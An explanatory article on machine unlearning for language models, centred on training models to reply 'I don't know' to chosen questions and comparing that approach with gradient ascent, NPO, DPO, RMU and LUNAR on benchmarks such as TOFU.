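# Training language models to answer "I don't know" as a method of unlearning

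## What unlearning asks of a model, and where refusal answers come in

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Large language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A common way to make one "forget" something is to collect questions about it and train the model to answer them with a ready-made refusal such as "I don't know" (IDK). This is called IDK training. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists refusal as one of three mainstream approaches. The other two are lowering the probability of the unwanted text and training the model on false substitute facts.

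Privacy was the original reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right (with exceptions) to make companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on that data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats that reading as unsettled. Copyright was the next reason, because models memorise passages of books, and the Harry Potter novels became a common test case.

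The third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They argue for unlearning on the grounds that attackers keep finding prompts that get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but a model cannot reveal knowledge it doesn't have. IDK training fits poorly with this argument because it uses a refusal to do the unlearning.

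No known procedure finds and erases a single training example in a model's weights, because, as Bogen and colleagues explain, the weights are not a database. The obvious alternative is to remove the offending documents from the training data and train a new model. But retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, it discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people might each file a request. It also requires finding every relevant passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens. A practical method therefore has to be cheaper. *LACUNA* (2026) sets four criteria: the model's answers to the targeted questions should change substantially, the change should carry over to paraphrases, other answers should stay the same, and the procedure should cost less than retraining.

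### The objective, and three ways to pursue it

Unlearning methods work with two collections of data. The forget set $D_F$ holds the questions, answers or texts whose content the model should lose. The retain set $D_R$ holds material it should go on answering correctly, often of much the same kind. A third ingredient is the retain model, a comparison model that never saw the forget set in training; ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned model from it. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write the usual objective as

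$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_F) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_R).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and the weight $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how heavily this loss counts. For the retain loss, most methods use either the ordinary training loss on the correct answers or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

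*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) divides forget losses into targeted and untargeted ones. Targeted unlearning trains the model to give a specified reply to forget-set questions, and IDK training is the standard example. Untargeted unlearning only trains the model away from the true answer, without specifying a replacement. Three untargeted methods serve as the usual comparisons.

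Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the true answers instead of lowering it. Since that loss has no upper limit, training can keep raising it indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent used alone soon reduces performance on everything else to zero and leaves the model producing gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

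Their remedy, NPO, borrows from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. NPO keeps only the bad half of the pair, so that, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, nobody has to specify what the model should answer instead. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

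where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the true answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. An answer that the model has already "forgotten" therefore stops pulling on the weights.

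RMU, which came out of the WMDP work, acts on the model's activations, the vectors it computes at its intermediate layers, rather than directly on its answers. On forget-set text, it pushes those activations towards a fixed random vector. Chen and colleagues show the result in Yi-34B, an open model. After RMU, the model answered a question about a plague attack with disconnected bits of text, but answered a question about clustering algorithms normally.

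### Suppression and removal

A falling forget loss is little evidence of whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. Suppression stops the model from stating knowledge it still holds, while removal takes the knowledge out of the weights. Bogen and colleagues argue that these are different goals and that neither guarantees the other. Even if a developer deleted every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrained, the new model might still draw a passable Spiderman from what it learned elsewhere. Conversely, a model may never print a phone number that its weights still encode. A law that requires deletion of the data calls for removal, while a publisher worried about pirated chapters may be content with suppression.

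*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model suppresses the knowledge under ordinary prompting. At the middle level, training has weakened the internal traces of the knowledge without eliminating them. At the highest, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. The paper places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level. IDK training is gradient-based, and tests of what knowledge remains in the weights after this training support placing it there too.

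### TOFU, the standard test bed

Checking a model against the top rung requires the retain model, which nobody has for a model trained on the web. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. A loose first prompt produced authors mostly born around 1975 whose books had "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in the titles, so they fixed the birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance. They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them briefly further) on the question-answer pairs. The ROUGE score (explained below) of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on these questions.

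The unlearning task is to undo part of this. The forget sets cover 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people), and the remaining authors form the retain set. A retain model now takes only one more fine-tuning run, on the retain set alone. This setup is somewhat less realistic, because the model picked up the knowledge in a late and brief stage of training, and because the benchmark supplies an exact retain set, which a company facing a deletion request would have to put together itself. Even so, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) lists TOFU among the three most cited and used benchmarks in the field and includes two IDK methods in its standard suite, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still describes TOFU as one of the most widely used.

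Maini and colleagues score each answer in three ways.

- **ROUGE** compares the text the model generates with the reference answer. The version in TOFU gives the share of the reference answer's words that turn up, in the same order, in the model's reply.
- **Answer probability** is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer $a$ given the question $q$, adjusted for length: $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens.
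- **Truth ratio** compares false answers with a true one. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer as $\tilde a$ and writes five false answers on the same pattern, and the ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the false ones over that of $\tilde a$.

For Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, the reworded correct answer is that her primary literary genre is Historical Fiction, and a false answer replaces this with Romance. A model that learned about her gives the correct answer a much higher probability, so its truth ratio is low. A model with no information about her tends to give the two answers more similar probabilities, so its ratio is closer to 1. The truth ratio is meant to detect when a model has stopped giving the right answer but still assigns it a higher probability than false ones.

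These measures are combined into two summary scores. The first, model utility, measures how well the model keeps what it should not forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which are the three measures taken on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts (with the truth ratio flipped so that higher is better). A single low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. This matters for refusals because, as Zhang and colleagues remark, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would, in a sense, have forgotten very well. Its low model utility would reveal the problem.

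Forget quality measures whether the model has forgotten what it should. It compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retain model's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from one distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the models. The score was about $2\times10^{-19}$ when a model that had learned all 200 authors was compared with one that had never seen the 10 per cent forget set. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and a form of IDK training. On the 1 per cent forget set, none reached the conventional threshold of 0.05, even with twice the usual number of passes over the data. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality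 had become useless for anything else.

Both scores can mislead. A model reduced to gibberish may give true and false answers equally tiny probabilities and so score very well on forget quality, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. Only its low utility would reveal the problem. ROUGE is also an imprecise indicator. Dorna and colleagues scored models that had and had not learned the forget set, and found that ROUGE ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

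A more awkward problem is that the retain model, which the unlearned model is supposed to resemble, made up answers instead of admitting ignorance when Yuan and colleagues asked it the forget-set questions. GPT-4o judged 74 per cent of its answers to be hallucinations, plausible but false. A model that replies "I don't know" therefore differs from the retain model by design. Yuan and colleagues think its behaviour is better, because people may believe and repeat an invented answer. They replace forget quality with a "forget efficacy" score that needs no retain model. The score is one minus the average of several measures of how much of the true answer remains. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss scored 75 out of 100 on the 1 per cent forget set but 2 on the 10 per cent set, where it barely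 forgot anything. NPO with the same retain loss scored 59 and 57.

### Two ways to teach "I don't know"

In September 2023, Ishibashi and Shimodaira's *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* proposed training models to answer "I don't know" as a privacy measure. In their example, a model asked where John Smith lives answers "1234 Oak Street". They fine-tune it to answer "I don't know" instead, and mix in questions it should still answer so that it does not learn to refuse those too. The IDK method in TOFU, which appeared within a few months, takes the same approach.

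That November, Zhang, Diao and colleagues, in *R-Tuning* (2023), taught models to express uncertainty for a nearly opposite purpose, which was to reduce hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for completing an answer whether or not it has the facts, which teaches it to guess. R-Tuning first puts every training question to the model and checks the reply. Questions the model gets right go into a "certain" set, and the others go into an "uncertain" one. In the main version, the training text then gives the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", according to the set. A variant replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this simpler form, with "I don't know" as the target wherever the knowledge is missing. The trained behaviour also extends to new questions. On one collection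 of questions with false premises, LLaMA-7B declined to answer 97 per cent of the time after R-Tuning and 18 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

R-Tuning and IDK training can use identical target answers, but they pair them with different questions. R-Tuning pairs "I don't know" with questions the model has just failed, so the answer is true. IDK training pairs it with questions chosen for their subject, which in TOFU the model has only recently learned to answer almost perfectly. The answer is false there when training begins, and it becomes true only if training also destroys the knowledge, which the target does not require.

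The two tasks also give the model different cues. Questions in R-Tuning's uncertain set tend to be unfamiliar to the model before any tuning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-7B's perplexity (roughly, how poorly it predicts the text) averaged 22 for the certain questions and 116 for the uncertain ones, and the uncertain questions also had higher perplexity on most of the other datasets. A model can learn to use such a difference to decide when to answer "I am unsure". TOFU's forget set offers no such cue, because before unlearning the model answers its questions as well as those in the retain set, and a question about a forget-set author's genre differs from one about a retain-set author's genre only in the name.

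## How a model is trained to answer "I don't know"

IDK training is ordinary fine-tuning on altered data. The version that Maini and colleagues built for TOFU starts with a model that has learned about all 200 authors, then repeats four steps.

1. Take a question from the forget set and throw away its answer.
2. Draw a refusal at random from a list of 100, such as "I'm not sure" or "I don't have that information", and attach it to the question.
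3. Draw a question at random from the retain set and leave its correct answer in place.
4. Compute the training loss on both pairs and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

In practice the weights change once per batch of 32, and training stops when every forget-set question has come up five times.

The loss is the same cross-entropy that taught the model about the authors in the first place. It measures how improbable the model finds the target answer, one token at a time. For a pair $x$ made up of a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, and a model with weights $\theta$,

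$$\ell(x,\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer's tokens before the $i$-th. The question serves only as a prompt, and its own tokens do not count towards the loss. If $L(D,\theta)$ is the average of $\ell$ over a data set $D$, the IDK loss is

$$L_{\text{idk}}(\theta) = L(D_R,\theta) + L(D_F^{\text{idk}},\theta).$$

Here $D_R$ is the retain set with its true answers, and $D_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the forget set with its answers replaced by refusals. The first term is the retain loss and the second is the forget loss. The two are weighted equally.

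The retain term, meant to keep refusals from spreading to other questions, uses rather little data. Maini and colleagues wanted the compute needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the forget set, so they draw no more retain-set examples than forget-set ones. The 1 per cent forget set has 40 questions, so five passes over it take a handful of weight updates and use at most 200 of the 3,960 questions the model should still answer.

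### One question worked through

Suppose Carmen Montenegro, the invented novelist, is in the forget set, and the question is which genre she mostly writes in. TOFU's answer begins with "Carmen", and the refusal "I don't have that information" begins with "I". Suppose also that each of these two words is a single token. The following numbers are made up.

Before unlearning, the model gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply and "I" a probability of 0.001. The training target is "I", so the cross-entropy on this token is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. It would be 0 if the model were certain to begin with "I".

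The model computes these probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each token. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the target. This gives −0.999 for "I", +0.95 for "Carmen" and a tiny positive number for every other token. Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so it raises the logit for "I" and lowers the one for "Carmen". The forget term doesn't include the true answer, so "Carmen" loses probability only because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

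Real training changes the weights, and the logits change as a result. If each update instead shifted the logits directly by the size of the gradient, the first token would develop like this:

| Updates | Probability of "Carmen" | Probability of "I" | Loss | Upward push on "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 3.35 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
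| 6 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

By the fourth update, "I" is slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a model that always picks the most probable token will start to refuse. The same process raises the probability of "don't" after "I", "have" after "don't", and so on to the end of the refusal.

The probability of the rest of the true answer does not fall in the same way. The forget term never shows the model the words "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", so it doesn't directly lower the probability of what follows them. This probably explains why Yuan and colleagues found that IDK training has little effect on the probability of the original answers. They average the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, computing each one given the answer's earlier tokens. If the answer has 12 tokens at 0.95 each and the first drops to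 0.04, the average falls only from 0.95 to 0.87.

### Why the loss has a floor

A probability cannot exceed 1, so $-\log p$ is at least 0, and so is each half of $L_{\text{idk}}$. Training slows down as the loss approaches 0, as the last column of the table shows. The push on "I" is 1 minus its probability, so it shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely.

The minimum loss is slightly higher with many refusal templates than with one. Yuan and colleagues write the forget term as an average over randomly drawn refusals, and a model cannot predict which one will be drawn. With 100 equally likely refusals, it minimizes the loss by giving each a probability of 1/100, for a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ summed over the whole refusal. At that point the average gradient of the forget term is zero.

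Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$ of the true answer, which has no lower bound. Halving the probability lowers the objective by 0.69 whether the probability was 0.9 or one in a billion. In the worked example, the downward push on the logit of "Carmen" would be 1 minus the probability of "Carmen". It would be only 0.05 at the start, when the model knows the answer, and close to 1 once the probability is near zero and there is little left to unlearn.

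Zhang and colleagues attribute the catastrophic collapse of gradient ascent to this property. They show that in a simple classifier, an example the model has already unlearned still contributes a gradient of constant size. For logistic regression, they prove that under some conditions on the data, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps with NPO.

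Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent still leaves the objective without a lower bound. The combined objective, which TOFU calls gradient difference, is $-L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta)$. It can keep falling while the model gets steadily worse on the retain set, as long as the loss on the forget set rises faster. In IDK training, the forget term can fall by at most its starting value, so it can offset only a limited rise in the retain term.

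Zhang and colleagues report that IDK training with a retain loss is generally more stable than the methods based on gradient ascent, but it was the least effective method in a small synthetic experiment. They trained a two-class classifier and had it unlearn 200 examples while keeping 1,000, with random coin-flip labels standing in for "I don't know". Within 1,200 steps, every method except the coin-flip one brought the classifier's predictions on the forget set very close to those of a retrained classifier. The coin-flip method ran at a tenth of the learning rate of NPO and DPO, which may have slowed it down. However, gradient ascent came as close at the same low rate, though it then ruined the predictions on the retained examples.

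A lower bound on the loss also does not stop a model from refusing too much. Whether it does depends on the retain term, which Yuan and colleagues later proposed replacing with the answer-preservation loss.

### Preferring the refusal to the true answer

Maini and colleagues call their method "Preference Optimization", which is confusing, since $L_{\text{idk}}$ contains no preference. It raises the refusal without comparing it with anything. The name comes from DPO, which does make a comparison. Applied to unlearning, DPO takes the refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ as the preferred answer to a forget-set question $x$ and the true answer $y$ as the rejected one. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the loss is

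$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the refusal has become since training began, and the second does the same for the true answer. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. Dropping the refusal from this formula (and doubling the constant in front) gives NPO. As with $L_{\text{idk}}$, researchers usually add a retain loss.

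At the start, both ratios are 1 and the gap is 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the loss is $\ln 2/0.1 \approx 6.9$. The last row of the table gives a later value if we treat the first token as the whole answer. The logarithm for the refusal has risen by 6.7 and the one for the true answer has fallen by 3.1. The gap is now 9.9 and the loss is about 3.2.

This loss also cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is multiplied by a weight that shrinks slowly as the gap grows. The weight begins at 0.5 and is still 0.27 in this example, when the gradient of the IDK loss is already close to zero. It would drop to 0.1 only at a gap of about 22, when the odds of the refusal against the true answer had grown more than a billionfold.

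Unlike the IDK loss, the DPO loss includes the true answer, so training lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the words "Historical Fiction" at the end. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the refusal and the true answer, it can fall even if the refusal never becomes likely, as long as the true answer becomes unlikely enough.

### Redirecting activations with LUNAR

Both losses so far specify the model's output, whereas *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) targets its internal activations. Many chat models already decline some questions because they are harmful or ask about something that doesn't exist. LUNAR makes forget-set questions produce activations like those the model has when it declines.

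The method begins with a collection of reference prompts that the model already turns down. Shen and colleagues use either harmful requests or 200 questions, written with GPT-4, about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. They run these prompts and the forget-set questions through the model and record the activations at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives what they call the unlearning vector,

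$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ref}}}[a_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}[a_0(x)],$$

where $a_0(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ in the original model and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference prompts. The vector points from "question the model answers" to "question the model declines". Earlier interpretability work had used differences of this kind to steer models, for example to switch off their refusals of harmful requests.

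Training then makes the shift permanent. *TULIP* (2026), a later unlearning paper, writes the loss compactly as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\lVert a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)-c\,r\rVert_2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\lVert a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $a_\theta(x)$ is the activation in the model under training and $c$ sets the size of the shift (Shen and colleagues simply add $r$). The first term moves each forget-set activation to its old value plus the shift. The second holds the retain-set activations where they were. Both terms are distances, so this loss has a floor at zero as well.

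LUNAR trains only one of the model's weight matrices, the down-projection, which is the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward network. Because this matrix is a linear map, choosing its entries is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Shen and colleagues derive that solution as evidence that training will converge, but they use gradient descent in practice because the exact calculation requires inverting a very large matrix.

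The choice of layer matters because a model steered towards its reaction to harmful requests may start calling harmless questions unethical. Shen and colleagues score each candidate layer by how closely the resulting replies resemble a plain statement that the information is unavailable, minus how closely they resemble a refusal because the request is harmful. They then use the layer with the highest score.

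An example of this result comes from PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between invented companies. Asked for one contract's effective date, a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO replied "I'm not sure what you're asking." The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date of the contract and named both companies. The target activations may help explain the difference. LUNAR creates them by adding the same vector to every forget-set activation, so the differences between questions remain and can still affect the refusal.

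Shen and colleagues acknowledge that LUNAR depends on the model already having a usable refusal. They found that fine-tuning often weakens a model's tendency to admit ignorance about made-up things. For facts learned in fine-tuning, harmful prompts therefore made a better reference set than questions about made-up things. The two sets worked equally well for facts from the original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

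### How the first version fared on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tried the original DPO objective in 2024, found it unstable and hard to optimise, and dropped it. Their reported results are for $L_{\text{idk}}$.

Those results were poor. On the 1 per cent forget set, Llama-2-7B kept its utility, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 with $L_{\text{idk}}$ or any of the other three methods. With Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, forget quality stayed below 0.001.

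Training was also erratic. In the early passes, utility fell sharply while forget quality improved. Later, utility gradually recovered and forget quality declined, so a plot of one against the other zigzags. Gradient difference showed the same pattern, but plain gradient ascent did not. Maini and colleagues suspect that the two methods with this pattern balance a forget loss against a retain loss unstably. A lower bound on the loss evidently does not prevent this instability.

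The worked example suggests how such a conflict could arise. Another TOFU question asks how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov has published, and the answer begins with "Yevgeny". If Grimkov is in the retain set, training on his question makes the model less likely to begin its answer with "I", while training on Montenegro's makes it more likely. The two questions have almost the same form, so until the model learns to tell them apart by name, each update that helps with one is likely to hurt the other.

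Low forget quality follows fairly directly from what the loss leaves out. Forget quality depends on the truth ratio, and the true and false sentences it compares for Montenegro both begin with "Carmen". When IDK training makes that first token improbable, it lowers both probabilities by nearly the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. A model can therefore refuse with near certainty while its truth ratio hardly changes.

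The ceiling of 0.01 did not hold in every later experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes instead of five, averaged over five runs and reported each method at its best point. Under these more generous conditions, some of the older methods passed 0.05 on the 1 per cent set. Only versions of NPO passed 0.05 on the 5 per cent set, and no older method, including IDK training and DPO, passed it on the 10 per cent set.

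### Scores in later comparisons

In 2025, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, including plain IDK training and DPO with refusals. They used Llama-3.2-1B, tested up to 27 settings for each method, and gave each method three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

- **Forgetting** combines four measures of how much of the true answer the model has lost.
- **Privacy** compares the unlearned model with the retain model on four membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data.
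- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a check that replies about the forget set are not gibberish, relative to the model before unlearning.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Dorna and colleagues also give a ranking that excludes privacy. SimNPO, which came first overall, is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the reference model.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
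|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

IDK training and DPO have almost the same overall score, for opposite reasons. Models given plain IDK training barely forget. Extraction strength, one of the four forgetting measures, is based on the shortest opening of the true answer that the model needs in order to complete the rest. If a model refuses when asked about Montenegro's genre but finishes the sentence correctly once someone supplies "Carmen Montenegro", it has forgotten very little by this measure. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility together, so 0.14 was the best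 that IDK training achieved in any setting they tried.

DPO explicitly lowers the probability of the true answer, and it forgets more than the retain model, whose forgetting score is only 0.31. This excess ruins DPO's privacy score because the true answer becomes far less likely than it would be under a model that never learned it, which makes the two models easy to tell apart.

DPO's rank therefore depends on the standard. If the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, DPO ranks near the bottom of the table. If the model only needs to lose the answers and stay useful, DPO ranks third of the eight methods, behind gradient difference and a method that trains the model on alternative answers. Plain IDK training ranks last by this second standard.

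Shen and colleagues use a measure that scores refusals more favorably. Their deviation score is the distance from an ideal model, whose replies contain none of the words in the true answers on the forget set and all of them on the retain set, so lower is better. With Llama-2-7B on PISTOL, LUNAR scored 7.8, DPO 22.8 and NPO 39.8. The model retrained without the forget set scored 34.1, worse than DPO, because its invented answers happened to share words with the true ones. A good deviation score is therefore evidence that a model avoids the words in the true answers, but little evidence that it resembles a retrained model.

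On TOFU, LUNAR's advantage over DPO depended heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 14.9 and DPO scored 15.2 (lower is better). Their scores were 13.1 and 20.2 on Google's Gemma-7B, and 14.3 and 60.7 on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Shen and colleagues had tuned DPO's learning rate separately for each model and data set, and they describe all the older methods as highly sensitive to it.

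## What a refusal gains over nonsense, invented answers and substitute facts

Unlearning can make the true answer unlikely, but the model still produces a reply, and most users see only that reply. It may be garbled text, a fluent but invented answer, a false fact that the developer planted, or a refusal. *From Evasion to Concealment* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each in reply to the same TOFU question, which asks whether the fictional author Moshe Ben-David has written any non-fiction.

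| Kind of reply | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Broken text | Gradient ascent after 150 steps | The word "running", over and over |
| Fluent invention | Retain model | He has also written a non-fiction piece on the background to the biblical narrative |
| Planted false fact | MEOW, Gu and colleagues' own method | He is exclusively a playwright and has never tried non-fiction |
| Refusal | DPO | "I'm not familiar with that topic." |

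Before unlearning, the model answered that Ben-David was known mainly for Islamic literature and that it was unclear whether he had written any non-fiction. On this question, a reader learns about as much from the refusal as from the original answer. The two fluent replies each add something made up, and they contradict each other.

### Where nonsense and inventions come from

Lowering the probability of the true answer does not determine what replaces it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, explain this with the formula that turns a model's logits $z$ into probabilities over its vocabulary $V$:

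$$\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})=\frac{e^{z(y_i)}}{\sum_{v\in V}e^{z(v)}}.$$

Training can shrink this fraction by lowering the logit of the true token or by raising the logit of any other, and the loss does not determine which. The model invents an answer if the probability moves to a plausible alternative, and produces incoherent text if it moves to arbitrary tokens.

The same method can produce both refusals and nonsense. When gradient ascent was at its highest forget quality, it produced a mostly readable reply that no information about Ben-David's non-fiction was publicly available, with a stray "nobodyben" in the middle. By step 150, the reply contained only "running".

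A fluent invented answer can also contain some true information. Yuan and colleagues asked their unlearned models for memorable books by Takashi Nakamura, another TOFU author. The NPO model listed two titles from the forget set and two made-up ones, and a reader has no way to tell which are which.

The same thing can happen with real people. When Yuan and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-3-8B forget 20 of them, the replies still contained about half the words of the correct answers. But a separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, classified only 7 per cent of the replies as implying the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that NPO tends to produce relevant but wrong answers. The errors also spread to 20 other people whom the model was supposed to remember. For them, the share of replies implying the correct answer fell from 63 to 13 per cent. Plain IDK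 training reduced that share to zero, but it did so by making the model refuse, so users didn't get the answer but weren't given a false one either.

Nonsense can also spread to questions outside the unlearned subject. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) tested models on generated questions, some close to the unlearned subject and some further away. In the worst case, 98.7 per cent of the questions drew irrelevant or nonsensical replies, although the original model could answer them. The procedure was designed to find failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would meet one.

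An unlearning method can also produce broken text on purpose. One of Yuan and colleagues' own methods trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on forget-set text, roughly as an untrained network would. On TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, the resulting model answered the Nakamura question by repeating a single Cyrillic letter. Its utility was 0.74, about the same as with their best version of IDK training, but its forget efficacy was much higher (0.95 against 0.74).

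The difference in forget efficacy comes almost entirely from probabilities that users never see. Both models' replies shared hardly any words with the true answers (ROUGE score of 0.04 for each), but the average token probability of the true answer was 0.01 in the model trained to produce nonsense and 0.70 in the one trained to refuse. Deliberate nonsense is therefore the stronger choice if the developer cares only about leakage, and refusal has to be justified by its benefits to the user.

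### The case for a refusal

The most obvious advantage of a refusal is that people can read it. It is also predictable. A developer who has chosen the wording can search for it automatically and test users' reactions in advance, whereas the output of a model trained with gradient ascent depends on when training stops.

A refusal also makes no claim about the subject, unlike a denial, which can look similar. One of the NPO models in Gu and colleagues' comparison replied that there was no publicly available non-fiction work by Ben-David, which may be false. "I'm not familiar with that topic" is a claim about the model. It may also be false, if the knowledge is still in the weights, but it leaves the user with no wrong belief about Ben-David. Some templates are true whether or not the model holds the answer, such as "I can't provide insights into that subject", a reply from Yuan and colleagues'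 best refusal model.

For privacy requests, Yuan and colleagues add two arguments against invented answers. First, someone who asked a company to delete their data, and then gets a wrong answer about themselves, cannot tell whether the unlearning caused it or the model was hallucinating. Second, to correct people who believed the wrong answer, the person might have to publish the facts they wanted deleted.

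### Two standards of success

A model can lack the information in the forget set and still not refuse questions about it, which is a problem for refusals as a method of unlearning. GPT-4o classified 74 per cent of the answers from TOFU's retain model, discussed in the first section, as hallucinations. A reply counted as a hallucination only if it answered the question directly and contradicted the reference answer, so replies such as "I don't know" did not count.

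The invented answers also resemble the true ones. Their average ROUGE score was 0.41, although the model had never seen the true answers. This is probably partly because answers reuse much of the question's wording. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents did, the retain model replied that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In TOFU, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. The reply is wrong about both parents but shares the name and the words "father" and "mother" with the reference answer.

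If successful unlearning means matching a model that never saw the data (the retain model), a plausible invented answer is close to ideal, while a uniform refusal is a deviation. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) defend this standard in their preprint, *MEOW*. They call refusals and nonsense "hard unlearning" and wrong but understandable answers "soft unlearning". Both do well when judged by distance from the original model, but only soft unlearning does well when judged by similarity to the retain model, a test they consider more rigorous and closer to real use.

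Forget quality applies the same standard, because a gap in either direction between the two models' truth ratios lowers the score. A model fails if it still prefers the true answers or if it avoids them more strongly than a model that never learned them would.

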